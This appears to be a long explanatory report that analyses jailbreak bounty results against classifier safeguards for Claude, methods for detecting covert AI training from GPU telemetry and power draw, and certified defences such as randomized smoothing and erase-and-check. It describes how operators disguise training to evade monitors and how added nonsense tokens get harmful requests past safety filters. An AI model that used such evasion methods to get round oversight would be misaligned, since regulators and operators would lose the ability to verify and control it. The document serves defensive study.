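To compare the four systems, Cunningham and colleagues counted serious failures, which they define as attacks that answered more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They divided these by the number of queries that testers had sent. The table adds 95% confidence intervals, calculated on the assumption that failures are independent and equally likely on every query:

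| System | Serious failures | Queries | Failures per 100,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 1.0–3.2 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.1–3.2 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.3–2.1 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.01–2.8 |

The exchange classifier had less than half as many failures per query as the separate classifiers, and the paper describes it as substantially more robust, but the difference could be due to chance. Apart from rounding, the interval for the exchange classifier contains the entire interval for the separate classifiers. Testers sent about a quarter of their queries to the exchange classifier, so if the two systems were equally easy to defeat, it should account for three or four of the 15 serious failures they found. It would account for two or fewer about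 25% of the time by chance.

These counts therefore don't show that the exchange classifier is better. If the true rates matched the observed ones, testers would need to send each system about 2.2 million queries to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The final system's single failure doesn't clearly separate it from the oldest system either, since a result at least that good would happen by chance about 15% of the time.

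Pooling the data gives somewhat stronger evidence. The three systems that judge request and answer together had 8 serious failures in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If all the systems were equally easy to defeat, the newer ones would do at least this well about 4.5% of the time. Together with the plausible mechanism, this suggests joint judging helps. But the tests also differed in other ways, since the company changed four of the eight questions and the bounty rules partway through, and the systems guarded different Claude models.

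The number of failures per query is also a strange measure of security, because it depends on how testers work. Someone who sends 10,000 slight variations of one idea adds 10,000 queries and perhaps one failure, while a more careful tester might find the same weakness in 50 queries. The queries aren't independent, so the intervals probably understate the real uncertainty. A rate of one in 198,000 doesn't mean that an attacker has to send 198,000 queries, or that a successful method will work only once.

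The time testers needed is a useful second measure, but the results are mixed. Against the separate classifiers, testers found four methods that got all eight questions answered, after an average of 27 hours of work by their own estimates. The one such method against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that got all eight questions answered by the final system, but testers found its one serious failure in only 30 hours.

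### What a concealed answer costs the attacker

A model that has to decode a scattered request and disguise its answer has a harder task than one that answers normally. Cunningham and colleagues measured how much this lowers performance by giving Claude Opus 4 a test of difficult multiple-choice science questions, on which guessing would score about 25%. The model scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% with one concealment method and 49% with another. It kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing with the first method and about half with the second.

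Such losses matter most to people who can't check the answers. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert attempting a complex scientific process needs reliable help with many separate steps. If each of five steps depended on one answer of this kind, and errors were independent, the chance of getting all five right would fall from 22% to about 3% with the milder method and 0.4% with the harsher one. Real steps differ from exam questions, and an expert could spot and correct some of the errors. The two methods also reduced accuracy by very different amounts, from which Cunningham and colleagues infer that attackers could probably develop others that preserve more of the model's ability.

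## Detecting hidden AI training from telemetry and power draw

Training a large AI model in secret means hiding weeks of work by thousands of chips. The chips draw current and move data through memory whatever the operator says they are doing. In 2026, one research team tried to detect disguised training from telemetry, the readings that chips report about their own activity. Another team used a sensor clamped around a chip's power cables.

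### Training and inference

AI training and inference run mostly on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. In training, the chips run examples through a model (the forward pass), calculate how each weight should change to reduce the error (the backward pass), and then change the weights (the update). Inference uses a finished model, for example to answer a chatbot's users, and needs only the forward pass.

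Regulators need to tell the two apart because some rules apply only to training above a certain size. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A US order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that these rules rely on companies' self-reported figures, and that neither the EU nor the US has set up an independent technical way to check them.

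Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud providers do some of the checking. Providers already know how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because they bill for that use. But a customer who rents 5,000 GPUs for three months could be training a model that falls under the rules or running a chatbot that doesn't, so the provider also has to identify the type of work. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably do this without reading a customer's code or data, though they list evasion among the unsolved problems.

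The distinction between training and inference isn't always clear. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, and *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* notes that a large part of that work is inference. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checking only totals, such as the split between training and inference, is unlikely to be sufficient.

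### What a disguise costs

An operator can try to hide training by running the chips at a lower or more irregular load, mixing a little training with a lot of inference, or mimicking other work, such as scientific calculations or cryptocurrency mining. The operator can also use less memory or divide the work among several GPUs so that each looks less busy.

Most of these disguises leave the chips idle or busy with something else part of the time. If a disguise halves the training speed, a three-month run takes six months or needs twice as many chips. Dilution may cost less for a company that would have run the inference anyway, because customers pay for that inference.

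### Nine counters, read once a second

In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested workload detectors against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test two months later in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Their detector uses nine counters that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. They read each counter once a second, which doesn't measurably slow the chip and reveals nothing about a model's weights or training data.

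The dataset contains 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to recent data-center hardware. Of these, 867 were training runs, about half of them disguised. The rest were inference or unrelated work such as video rendering. From each window of readings, usually 30 seconds long, the detector computes 166 features, such as how much the power varies and whether it rises and falls in a regular rhythm.

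On runs kept out of its training data, the detector classified 98.2% of windows correctly, with a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. Other runs with the same disguise could be in the training data, so this test is closer to a random split than to a test on new disguises. When the team trained the detector on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it classified over 99% of undisguised work correctly.

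Rahman and Tajdari developed 20 families of disguise over five rounds. In each round, they designed disguises to exploit the detector's weaknesses and then retrained it on them. They also held out each family in turn:

| Kind of disguise | Families | Detected before training on any disguise | Detected with the family held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed load or timing | 6 | 0–96% | 59–100% |
| Reduced memory use | 1 | 18% | 98% |
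| Imitation of other work | 2 | 18–36% | 99–100% |
| Training made to resemble inference | 3 | 52–100% | 87–100% |
| Combinations | 2 | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Several GPUs | 4 | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Designed from the detector's internals | 2 | not tested | 43–87% |

The mean detection rate on held-out families was 95.2% for the first 18 and 92.2% for all 20. But the detector caught one of the simplest disguises, training at a low load, only 59% of the time.

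For the last two families of disguises, the evaders could study the fourth-round detector's internals. That detector caught one of the families only 6% of the time. After retraining on both, it caught all of the disguises. When the team trained it on only one family and tested it on the other, it caught 87% in one case and 43% in the reverse case.

The 6% is probably a better guide than the 43% to what happens when an operator obtains the detector in use, because the 43% comes from a retrained detector that nobody had yet tried to defeat. Rahman and Tajdari call a stolen detector a disaster scenario and say further rounds are needed to find out whether someone with full access can always defeat it.

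The results for several GPUs matter most for large models, which don't fit on one chip. GPUs that train a model together have to exchange data in characteristic patterns, which give the detector additional evidence. The four families of disguises in this group vary only two ideas, so holding out one family still left similar disguises in the training data. But even the detector trained on no disguises caught at least 72% of them. The experiments used at most eight GPUs in one machine, whereas a frontier model may train on tens of thousands.

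### False flags across 10,000 GPUs

Suppose a cloud provider checks each of 10,000 GPUs once and none of them is training a model. If the 3.06% false-alarm rate applies to each GPU checked, the detector flags about 306 of them. If 100 of the GPUs are secretly training, it flags about 99 of those and wrongly flags about 303 of the other 9,900, so only about a quarter of the flags are correct.

Continuous monitoring would produce far more false flags, because the 3.06% false-positive rate applies to each 30-second window. A day has 2,880 such windows, so 10,000 GPUs would produce 28.8 million windows and about 880,000 false flags. These probably wouldn't be spread evenly. A customer whose inference looks like training would be flagged repeatedly, while most others might never be. Pooling many windows removes random errors, but it doesn't remove errors caused by a workload that consistently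 resembles training.

A provider that is looking only for very large training runs can ignore scattered flags and investigate when most of one customer's GPUs are flagged at once. But if the detector mistakes a chatbot for training, a customer running that chatbot on 2,000 GPUs would look like a large training run. The false-alarm rate could also differ in a real data center. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they didn't test some common kinds of work, including inference for many users at once.

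### The energy argument

Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use will always limit how well an operator can hide training. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a token takes about three times as much as inference on it. In their view, an operator can shift this energy use or reduce it by training less, but can't avoid it without giving up the weight updates.

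Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, but a power meter measures energy use per second, which also depends on how quickly the GPU processes tokens. Suppose a GPU draws 600 watts while processing 3,000 tokens a second in inference. If it trains on 1,000 tokens a second instead, it does about as much computation and may draw about the same power. The operator can also reduce the power draw by training even more slowly.

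Measuring for longer doesn't solve this problem. Over an hour, the GPU in the example uses 0.6 kilowatt-hours whether it runs inference or training. It processes 10.8 million tokens in inference and 3.6 million in training, so to tell them apart the verifier would need a reliable count of the tokens that the operator's customers received.

Some of Rahman and Tajdari's own results also suggest that the level of activity isn't enough to identify training. On one GPU model, they measured how many calculations were done per byte of data moved for 286 ways of running work other than training. In 101 of them, the figure was in the range typical of training. The version of the detector they recommend first decides whether the work is AI, and then whether it is training or inference. The second step ignores absolute power levels and relies on patterns over time, partly so that an operator can't fool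 it by matching a typical level.

Energy is more useful for bounding how much computation a site can do. A site that draws one megawatt can't do as much computation as one that draws a hundred megawatts with similar chips in the same time, however well it disguises the work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper bound on the hidden computation that is consistent with a given power record.

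### Who controls the readings

All of Rahman and Tajdari's results assume that the counter readings are genuine. If an operator replaces the readings with a recording of ordinary inference, even a perfect detector will classify the recording as inference.

This is less of a problem when a cloud provider monitors a customer, because the provider controls the machine that reads the counters. It's much harder for a regulator to monitor a company that owns its chips and controls all the software on them. For that case, Rahman and Tajdari list three requirements. The monitoring program must read the counters through a path the owner can't tamper with, the chip must sign the readings so that nobody can swap or replay them, and the hardware must verify that the monitoring program is unaltered.

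Chips don't yet meet these requirements. Ansari says that the performance counters on current chips are accessible through firmware, the chip's built-in software, and that manufacturers designed them to find faults rather than resist tampering. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) name protection against tampering, possibly by states, as an open problem. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) looks for signs of activity in timing and memory behavior that might remain useful when the verifier trusts neither the GPU nor the computer it is in.

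Another option is to measure power from outside the computer. Rahman and Tajdari plugged one desktop computer into a power meter and compared the meter's readings with the GPU's own counter. The two agreed well for ordinary work, with each extra watt on the counter adding about 0.97 watts at the wall. The meter also picked up activity that the GPU counters missed. Some disguises made the CPU work hard, and the power used outside the GPU rose from about 70 or 80 watts to around 200.

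### A sensor on the power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 GPU. The sensor measured the current about 10 million times a second in five-second recordings. An inspector could own such a sensor, so the operator couldn't alter its readings through software.

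One study used 930 recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Its detector distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models kept out of its training data. The weight-update phase was the most useful for telling them apart, because the chip spends much of it waiting for memory and draws noticeably less current.

They then added 680 recordings of disguised training, using four strategies. The table gives 95% intervals for the detection rates across the 17 models. It also shows how much each strategy slowed training compared with ordinary training of the same model, which the team measured on four models:

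| Strategy | Trained on ordinary work only | Also trained on the other three strategies | Loss of training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the weight update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slowing the work | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Dilution with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Dilution of low-rank adaptation | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

Low-rank adaptation trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so its updates are short and easy to miss among large amounts of inference. Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught a disguise based on this method only 43% of the time. Low-rank adaptation can adapt an existing model but is less flexible than full training, so this disguise, the hardest to detect, is a bigger problem for rules on modifying models than for rules on building large new ones.

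A 28% loss of speed makes a training run take about 1.4 times as long, and a 69% loss makes it take about 3.2 times as long. A company competing closely with others might find even the smaller delay unacceptable, while a government with spare chips might accept the larger one.

Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection of the fourth strategy to at least 98% by adding a rule that checks for the brief drop in current during a weight update. They designed this rule after seeing how their detector failed on that strategy, so the 98% is weaker evidence about new disguises than the other held-out results. They set the rule's threshold so that it caused no extra false alarms on the ordinary recordings used for calibration, but it did cause some on recordings kept out of calibration.

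The two studies don't show which kind of measurement is better, because they used different disguises and only Rahman and Tajdari tested evaders who had studied the detector. Gargiulo and Kulp misquote the earlier study's mean accuracy on held-out families as 98.2%, which is its accuracy on familiar families. The correct figure for all 20 families is 92.2%.

### Comparing the current with declared work

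In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested Gargiulo and Kulp's published detectors on new recordings from an H200. At the default threshold, the version trained only on ordinary workloads wrongly flagged 2.4% of windows in which a model was reading prompts, but it missed all the training in one run where training and inference shared the GPU. The version trained on disguised workloads caught that run but wrongly flagged 100% of the prompt-reading windows.

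Prompt reading wasn't new to either detector, since Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings consisted entirely of it, but Kimpson used a much smaller model and different measurement settings. The result suggests that a detector's false-alarm rate in one laboratory may be a poor predictor of its rate in another, and that training the detector on disguises can make this worse.

Kimpson's alternative needs no examples of training. The operator declares what work the GPU will do, the inspector records that work, and a monitor flags anything that looks different. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows for each of five kinds of disguise. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

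An alarm shows only that the GPU did something undeclared, which might be harmless. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for most of that time and spent only 28 minutes answering requests. The monitor raised no false alarms during those 28 minutes, but the true rate could still be as high as 6.3 an hour. Kimpson's disguises also didn't adapt to the monitor or include diluted low-rank adaptation.

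The method depends on honest recordings of the declared work. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of 340 windows of declared work would exceed it, then added 18 windows of training to that set. Since 18 of 358 windows is just over 5%, the threshold rose to the level of the training scores, and the monitor missed the hidden run that most resembled declared work. The monitor raised fewer false alarms than before and still flagged undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with an obvious example would have concluded that it worked. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings and test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work.

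### Metering a whole building

Putting a sensor on every GPU may be impractical in a data center with thousands of them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, consider a single meter on the building's power supply. When many GPUs train a model together, they calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, so the building's total power draw rises and falls about once a second.

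The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon fails to detect it. Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar that follows a slowly changing frequency. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, at a 1% false-alarm rate.

They then tested eight ways an operator who knows the detector could hide the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step worked well. Its most effective form hid training in 73% of five-minute windows without slowing the chips. But the model learned less from each step, and in an experiment with a very small model, the operator needed 93% more computing to reach the same result. Another form needed 267% more and hid less.

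Pooling the windows over a full day caught 87% of the runs that used the most effective disguise, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day-long run. Of the 26 missed runs, 25 would probably have escaped detection no matter how long the monitoring lasted, because they triggered the detector hardly more often than harmless work did.

These detection rates come from simulated power data, and the team built its own simulation of inference without checking it against real measurements. Other work with a regular rhythm can also set off the detector. An operator might smooth out the rhythm with batteries, which data centers may install anyway to protect the power grid. The simulations didn't include batteries. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a second meter on them, since they would have to charge and discharge in the same rhythm as the training.

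## How a mathematical robustness certificate is built

The detection rates for essays, malware, chatbot requests and power readings all come from disguises that somebody tried. A robustness certificate also covers untried disguises, as long as they belong to a stated set of changes. Researchers can't check those changes one by one. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) calculate in *RS-Del* that checking every way to edit up to 128 bytes of a program file would take more than 10^308 runs of the detector. Researchers instead build detectors that let them reason about all the changes at once.

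### Voting on noisy copies

Suppose a detector of AI-generated images has to judge a picture whose pixels someone may have altered slightly to fool it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to turn any such detector into one that comes with certificates. The operator makes many copies of the picture and adds random noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value in every copy. The original detector, known as the base classifier, judges each copy, and the new "smoothed" detector returns the majority verdict.

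The copies are only a sample of all possible noisy copies, so the operator computes a lower confidence bound, p, on the share that the base classifier would flag among all of them. If p is above one half, the certified radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ from the bell-curve model. For example, 95% of a standard bell curve lies below 1.645, so Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645. With σ = 0.5 and a bound of 0.95, the radius is 0.5 × 1.645 ≈ 0.82.

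The radius is a distance. The operator measures the distance between the original and altered images by squaring the change in each pixel value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. A distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

The proof looks for the worst base classifier that is consistent with the vote. An alteration of size δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all the classifiers that flag 95% of the original cloud, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Since 95% of the cloud lies on the flagged side, this boundary is 1.645σ away from the original picture. After the move, it's only 1.645σ − δ away, and the share of flagged copies is

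Φ(1.645 − δ/σ).

With σ = 0.5, an alteration of size 0.4 lowers the share to 80% at worst, and one of size 0.82 can lower it to 50%, which ends the majority. The real base classifier probably has a more favorable boundary, but the vote can't rule out the flat one, so no larger radius can be proved from the vote alone.

The proof assumes nothing about how the base classifier works, so it applies even to neural networks that are too large to analyze. But it requires noise of the same strength on every pixel value. The base classifier also has to be accurate on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on them.

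Certifying a large radius requires many copies. If the base classifier flags all n copies, the best lower bound on its probability of flagging a copy is 0.001^(1/n) at 99.9% confidence, by the same reasoning as for a test without misses. This bound is 0.933 for 100 copies and 0.99993 for 100,000, so using a thousand times as many copies raises the certified radius only from 1.5σ to 3.8σ. In their tutorial *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, Delattre and Cao (2025) say that certification usually requires 10,000 to 100,000 copies per item.

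For ImageNet, a collection of photos in many categories, Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies of each photo, which took 110 seconds per photo. The table shows their results for the best noise level at each radius. Certified accuracy is the share of photos that the smoothed classifier got right with a certificate of at least that radius.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered photos |
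|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Stronger noise allows larger radii but hides more of the photo, so accuracy falls. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because it relies on a random sample. An operator who issues 10,000 certificates should expect up to ten to be invalid.

An operator who only wants a decision can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a decision took 0.15 seconds, but the smoothed classifier abstained on 12% of photos because the vote was too close. An attacker can cause abstentions, so a detector's operator has to decide in advance whether an abstention counts as a flag.

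### Deleting bytes at random

Bell-curve noise makes little sense for a program file, which is a sequence of bytes, because adding 0.3 to a byte doesn't produce another byte. Inserting one byte near the start also shifts every byte after it, so a position-by-position comparison would count it as a very large change. Huang and colleagues therefore measure changes by edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one file into the other.

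The RS-Del method makes many copies of a file and deletes each byte from each copy with probability p. The base classifier labels what is left of each copy, and the labels are counted as votes, as before.

Suppose a malware author replaces r bytes of a flagged file. Each copy loses all r replaced bytes with probability p^r. Such a copy could equally have come from the original file, because the two files differ only in those bytes. The change can therefore affect the verdict only on the remaining copies, a share of 1 − p^r. The vote falls by at most that share, even if the base classifier flagged all of those copies before the change and none after it.

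Let v be the original vote and t the share of votes needed for a flag. The altered file is still flagged if v − (1 − p^r) is at least t, which means that

r ≤ log(1 + t − v) / log p.

With p = 0.995, a vote v of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, the right-hand side is log(0.55) / log(0.995) = 119.3, so the certificate covers 119 edits. In practice, v is again a lower confidence bound computed from a sample of copies.

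An author who can only insert bytes is slightly easier to defend against. All r inserted bytes disappear with probability p^r, and the rest of the copy then gets the original vote, so the new vote is at least p^r × v. This bound covers up to 128 insertions, and a similar argument covers up to 459 removals. Huang and colleagues prove that replacements are the worst case, so the radius of 119 holds for any mixture of the three.

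They tested the method with MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. Without smoothing, it classified 98.9% of the files in a public collection correctly. The last column of the table gives the largest radius that the formula allows, which requires a unanimous vote:

| Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
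| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 6 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 138 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 692 bytes |

The base classifier did surprisingly well when it saw only one byte in 200. At that deletion rate (99.5%), certified accuracy at a radius of 128 bytes was 91%. The median radius is already almost as large as the formula allows, so a better base classifier would barely increase it. To increase it further, the developer would have to delete more bytes, but accuracy dropped sharply when 99.9% were deleted.

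A change of 128 bytes can be enough to evade simpler tools. When Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of handwritten detection rules on a second collection, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes. But the median radius of 137 bytes is about 0.06% of a file's size, and many attacks add much more. The smoothed detector also did worse on this collection. With 99% of bytes deleted, its accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 98.9% without smoothing.

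Randomized smoothing is also slow. In the benchmark of Windows malware detectors by Ponte and colleagues, the speed scores imply that MalConv took about 0.02 seconds per file on an ordinary processor and about 1.7 seconds with random deletion. Mainly for this reason, detectors with randomized smoothing came last in the overall ranking. One rose from 22nd place to 4th when the ranking excluded speed. Random deletion also can't be used with detectors that run a program and watch it, since a program with most of its bytes missing won't run.

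Some detectors use voting without any randomness. DRSM, which Saha and colleagues published in 2023, cuts a file into windows of fixed size, classifies each one separately and takes a majority vote. Suppose it classifies 16 of 20 windows as malicious. An attacker who alters one continuous stretch of the file must touch at least six windows to produce a tie. A stretch up to four windows long touches at most five, so altering it cannot change the verdict, and this guarantee has no sampling error. But inserting a byte near the start of the file may change the content of every later window. Huang and colleagues also object that many published attacks are not confined to a single stretch.

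### A radius that doesn't follow

A smoothing certificate is valid only for the kind of noise that its proof assumes. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) combine two kinds of noise. They describe each program by 2,381 numerical features, divided into groups of about 50. For each noisy copy, they set a random 20% of the groups to zero and add bell-curve noise to 10% of the remaining features, with a standard deviation of 0.3. They then take a vote over 50 copies and compute the certified radius with the formula from Cohen and colleagues.

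With only 50 copies, the radius can't be large. Giri and colleagues compute the lower bound on the vote with the Wilson interval, a common approximation. At their confidence level of 99.9%, a unanimous vote gives a bound of about 0.82 (it would be 0.93 at 95%), so the largest possible radius at their noise level is 0.3 × 0.92, or about 0.28. A Wilson interval's true coverage can be somewhat lower than the stated level, which is a weakness in a proof. For a unanimous vote, however, the Wilson bound is lower than the exact bound of 0.87, and therefore more conservative, so the interval isn't the main problem.

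The main problem is that most features get no noise. The chance that a given feature is neither set to zero nor made noisy is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, so in 72% of the copies the base classifier receives exactly the value that the malware author chose for that feature.

This is enough to break the guarantee. Suppose one feature of a malicious program has the value 1.00, and the base classifier flags every program unless this feature lies between 1.005 and 1.015. Classifiers built from decision trees, like the one in the study, can have such narrow gaps. The base classifier flags about 99.9% of the noisy copies, so a vote of 50 will usually be unanimous and the program gets the radius of 0.28. The program's author now changes the feature by 0.01, to 1.01, which is far inside the supposedly safe radius. The value then falls into the gap in 72% of the copies, and the program gets through.

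*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) states that, in general, a smoothing guarantee depends on how far the distribution of noisy copies of the original item is from that of the altered item. If the noise covers every feature, a small change shifts the distribution only slightly. With the noise Giri and colleagues use, even a tiny change to one feature makes at least 72% of the copies different.

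The deletion argument doesn't support the certificate either. Setting a group to zero removes all changes within it, but this happens only 20% of the time, so the vote could fall by up to 80 percentage points. To certify even one changed group this way, the detector would have to set each group to zero more than half the time.

The paper's appendix makes a stronger claim, that the verdict is guaranteed to stay the same whatever a particular program-rewriting tool does. But even a valid radius would cover only rewrites that change the features by less than that radius. If a feature is a count, such as the number of imported functions, adding one function changes it by 1, more than three times 0.28.

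The smoothed detector may still work well. It caught 99.86% of malware that the tool had rewritten, but the ordinary detector caught 99.80%. The two differed clearly only when the team also damaged the features with the same kind of noise used to train the smoothed detector.

### Protecting only the decision to flag

Smoothing can certify both a decision to flag an item as carrying the signal and a decision to pass it as harmless. A concealing party only wants to turn a flag into a pass, so a detector's designer can give up the certificate for passes to get a stronger one for flags, called a one-sided certificate.

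With random deletion, the operator lowers the threshold. Suppose the detector flags a file when at least 5% of its copies look malicious. With 99.5% of bytes deleted and a unanimous vote, the radius rises from 138 to 597 edits for a malicious file and shrinks from 138 to 10 for a harmless one. Huang and colleagues reached a median radius of up to 582 bytes for malware without losing accuracy. Ponte and colleagues kept a simple majority for all their certified detectors because they feared that a different threshold might interfere with the certificates. For random deletion, at least, the proof holds at any threshold, provided the developer calculates the radius for that threshold.

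Pfrommer describes a neural network that is one-sided by design. Its score is a convex function of the item's features, so its graph curves upward like a bowl and never dips below any of its tangents. Suppose the score of a flagged email is 3 points above the threshold, and the tangent at that point falls by at most 2 points per unit of distance. The tangent stays above the threshold within a distance of 1.5, and the score is never below the tangent, so the email is still flagged if its features move less than that distance. If computing the features can magnify a change to the email, the developer divides the distance by the largest possible magnification.

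Computing the certificate takes milliseconds and requires no sampling. It doesn't work for unflagged items, because a tangent doesn't limit how quickly a convex score can rise. Convexity also restricts what the network can learn. On photos of cats and dogs, a version that worked directly on the pixels correctly classified only 73.4% of its training examples, although Pfrommer and his co-authors prove that a perfect solution exists.

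A one-sided certificate guarantees that attackers cannot disguise a harmful input as harmless within set limits, but it does not stop them from making a harmless input look harmful. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, do not consider this a problem for chatbots, since few users would try to get their own innocent requests refused. It might matter more for malware detection, where criminals could overwhelm a company's analysts with harmless files that look malicious.

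### Erasing what may have been added

Kumar and colleagues built a one-sided certificate for requests to language models. It covers attacks that add tokens to a harmful request. The added tokens are often apparent nonsense that a program found by trial and error. They can get the request past a safety classifier even though a reader would still understand what the user wants.

Erase-and-check uses an ordinary safety classifier as a filter. In the simplest case, the attacker may add up to d tokens to the end of a request. The detector runs the filter on the full request, then on the request without its last token, without its last two tokens, and so on up to d. It flags the request if the filter flags any of these versions.

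For example, the book club's filter might flag "Tell me who the murderer is" but miss it when a user adds 12 nonsense tokens. If d is 20, the detector will at some point erase exactly those 12 tokens, leaving the original question. The filter flags that question, so the detector flags the whole message. The same is true for any added text of up to 20 tokens, however the user chose it.

The certified detection rate is therefore at least the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests, which the developer can measure without running any attacks. That rate was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task. The test requests came from the same public collection as DistilBERT's training examples. A filter may do much worse on unfamiliar requests, as several guard models did in Young's tests, and the certified rate would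 then fall too.

The amount of computation depends on where the attacker can add text. For a message of 100 tokens and d = 20, the filter has to check:

| What the attacker may add | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 20 tokens scattered anywhere | about 7 × 10^20 |

Even for three scattered tokens, there are 166,751 versions to check. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attacks that scatter single tokens through a request, but included this case to show that the method could be extended. One of the shortcuts they tested checks only a random 30% of the shortened versions. It still caught more than 90% of the harmful requests disguised by one well-known attack, but it has no certificate because it may skip the version that contains only the original harmful request.

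Each additional check adds another chance of a false alarm. But the shortened versions of a request overlap heavily, so the filter tends to make the same mistakes on them. With d = 20 and text added only at the end, the detector wrongly flagged only 3% of harmless requests with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT, which had also been trained on shortened harmless requests. Longer erasures produce more false alarms.

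Some false alarms are unavoidable, even with a perfect filter, because the guarantee applies to every short addition, including those that make a request innocent. "Tell me who the murderer is in last month's book" is harmless if everyone has finished that book. But its first six words are the forbidden question, so the detector has to flag the longer version too. Huang and colleagues point to a similar difficulty with "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A certificate that covers every one-word change would require the same verdict for all three.

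The certificate also does not cover a user who rewords or encodes the request, because erasing cannot restore the original words. Delattre and Cao conclude that certified defenses are still narrow for prompts and much stronger for images.

### Features that can only rise

All the certificates above for files and prompts assume a limit on the number of edits. This assumption suits malware poorly, because the victim never looks at the file and the malware's author can add megabytes of useless material. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) limits the kind of edit instead. An author can easily add things to a finished program, but removing things without breaking it usually requires the source code, which many criminals who buy malware don't have.

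Their certificate has two conditions. The permitted changes can only raise the features, never lower them, and the detector's score never falls when a feature rises. A score with this property is called monotone. If P is a flagged program and P′ is the same program after any number of permitted changes, then

score(P′) ≥ score(P) ≥ threshold,

so the detector flags P′ as well. This is the paper's first proposition, and the certificate has no radius. The author can add a thousand sections to the file without getting it through.

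The choice of features matters because a program's author can lower some of them by adding useless functions. If 10 of a program's 40 imported functions have to do with encryption, adding 60 useless ones cuts that share from 25% to 10%, while the total number of imported functions can only rise. Many standard features are proportions like this. Gimenez and colleagues therefore chose 40 features by hand, including the number of sections, the number of imported functions and signs of tampering such as a missing signature.

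Their second proposition is a converse: any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone detector on suitably processed features. The simplest way is to use the robust detector's verdict as the only feature, with 1 for "flag" and 0 for "pass". No permitted change can turn a 1 into a 0, so the feature never falls. The published proof uses the detector's score instead, which requires that permitted changes never lower the score, a slightly stronger condition than the paper's definition of robustness. Monotone detectors therefore don't exclude any good solution in principle, but the result doesn't help a developer who lacks a robust detector find the right features.

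Gimenez and colleagues compared ordinary and monotone detectors on their 40 features and on EMBER, a standard set of a few thousand. They ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious programs and counted a program as resistant if none of the attacks got it past the detector:

| Detector | AUROC, 40 features | Resistant, 40 features | AUROC, EMBER | Resistant, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.90 | 100% | 0.92 | 82% |
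| Monotone neural network | 0.69 | 100% | 0.87 | 72% |
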